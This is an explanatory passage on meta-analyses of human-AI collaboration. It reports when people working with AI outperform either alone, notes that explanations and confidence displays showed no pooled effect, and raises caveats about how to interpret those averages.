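People usually did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. A person who is more accurate than the AI can keep most of her own answers and gain from the few she changes, while a person who is less accurate will do worse than the AI if she overrules it too often.

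One set of experiments in the review illustrates this with two tasks that used the same interface, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. Working alone, people were right on 55% of the hotel reviews. With the AI they were right on 69%, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

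Explanations, displayed confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference to the pooled results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give explanations and confidence less attention and study how to divide the work between people and AI. This would fit the proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to send some X-rays to the AI alone and others to a radiologist alone.

This is reasonable evidence against a large average benefit from adding either feature, but it doesn't show that displays have no effect. The analysis compared experiments that included explanations with other experiments that didn't, and the two groups may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI. Differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation in results. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI,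 but they had too few studies to check. Their search ended before most experiments with written explanations from language models appeared.

A pooled result, like any average of accuracy, can also hide opposite effects. For example, a display might make clinicians more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice.

Meta-analyses limited to medicine can also miss the effect of display format. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite one by Mingyang Chen and colleagues (2024), in which AI cut the time needed to read medical images by 27% and raised sensitivity by 12% in relative terms. Those averages are for AI assistance as a whole and don't compare display formats.
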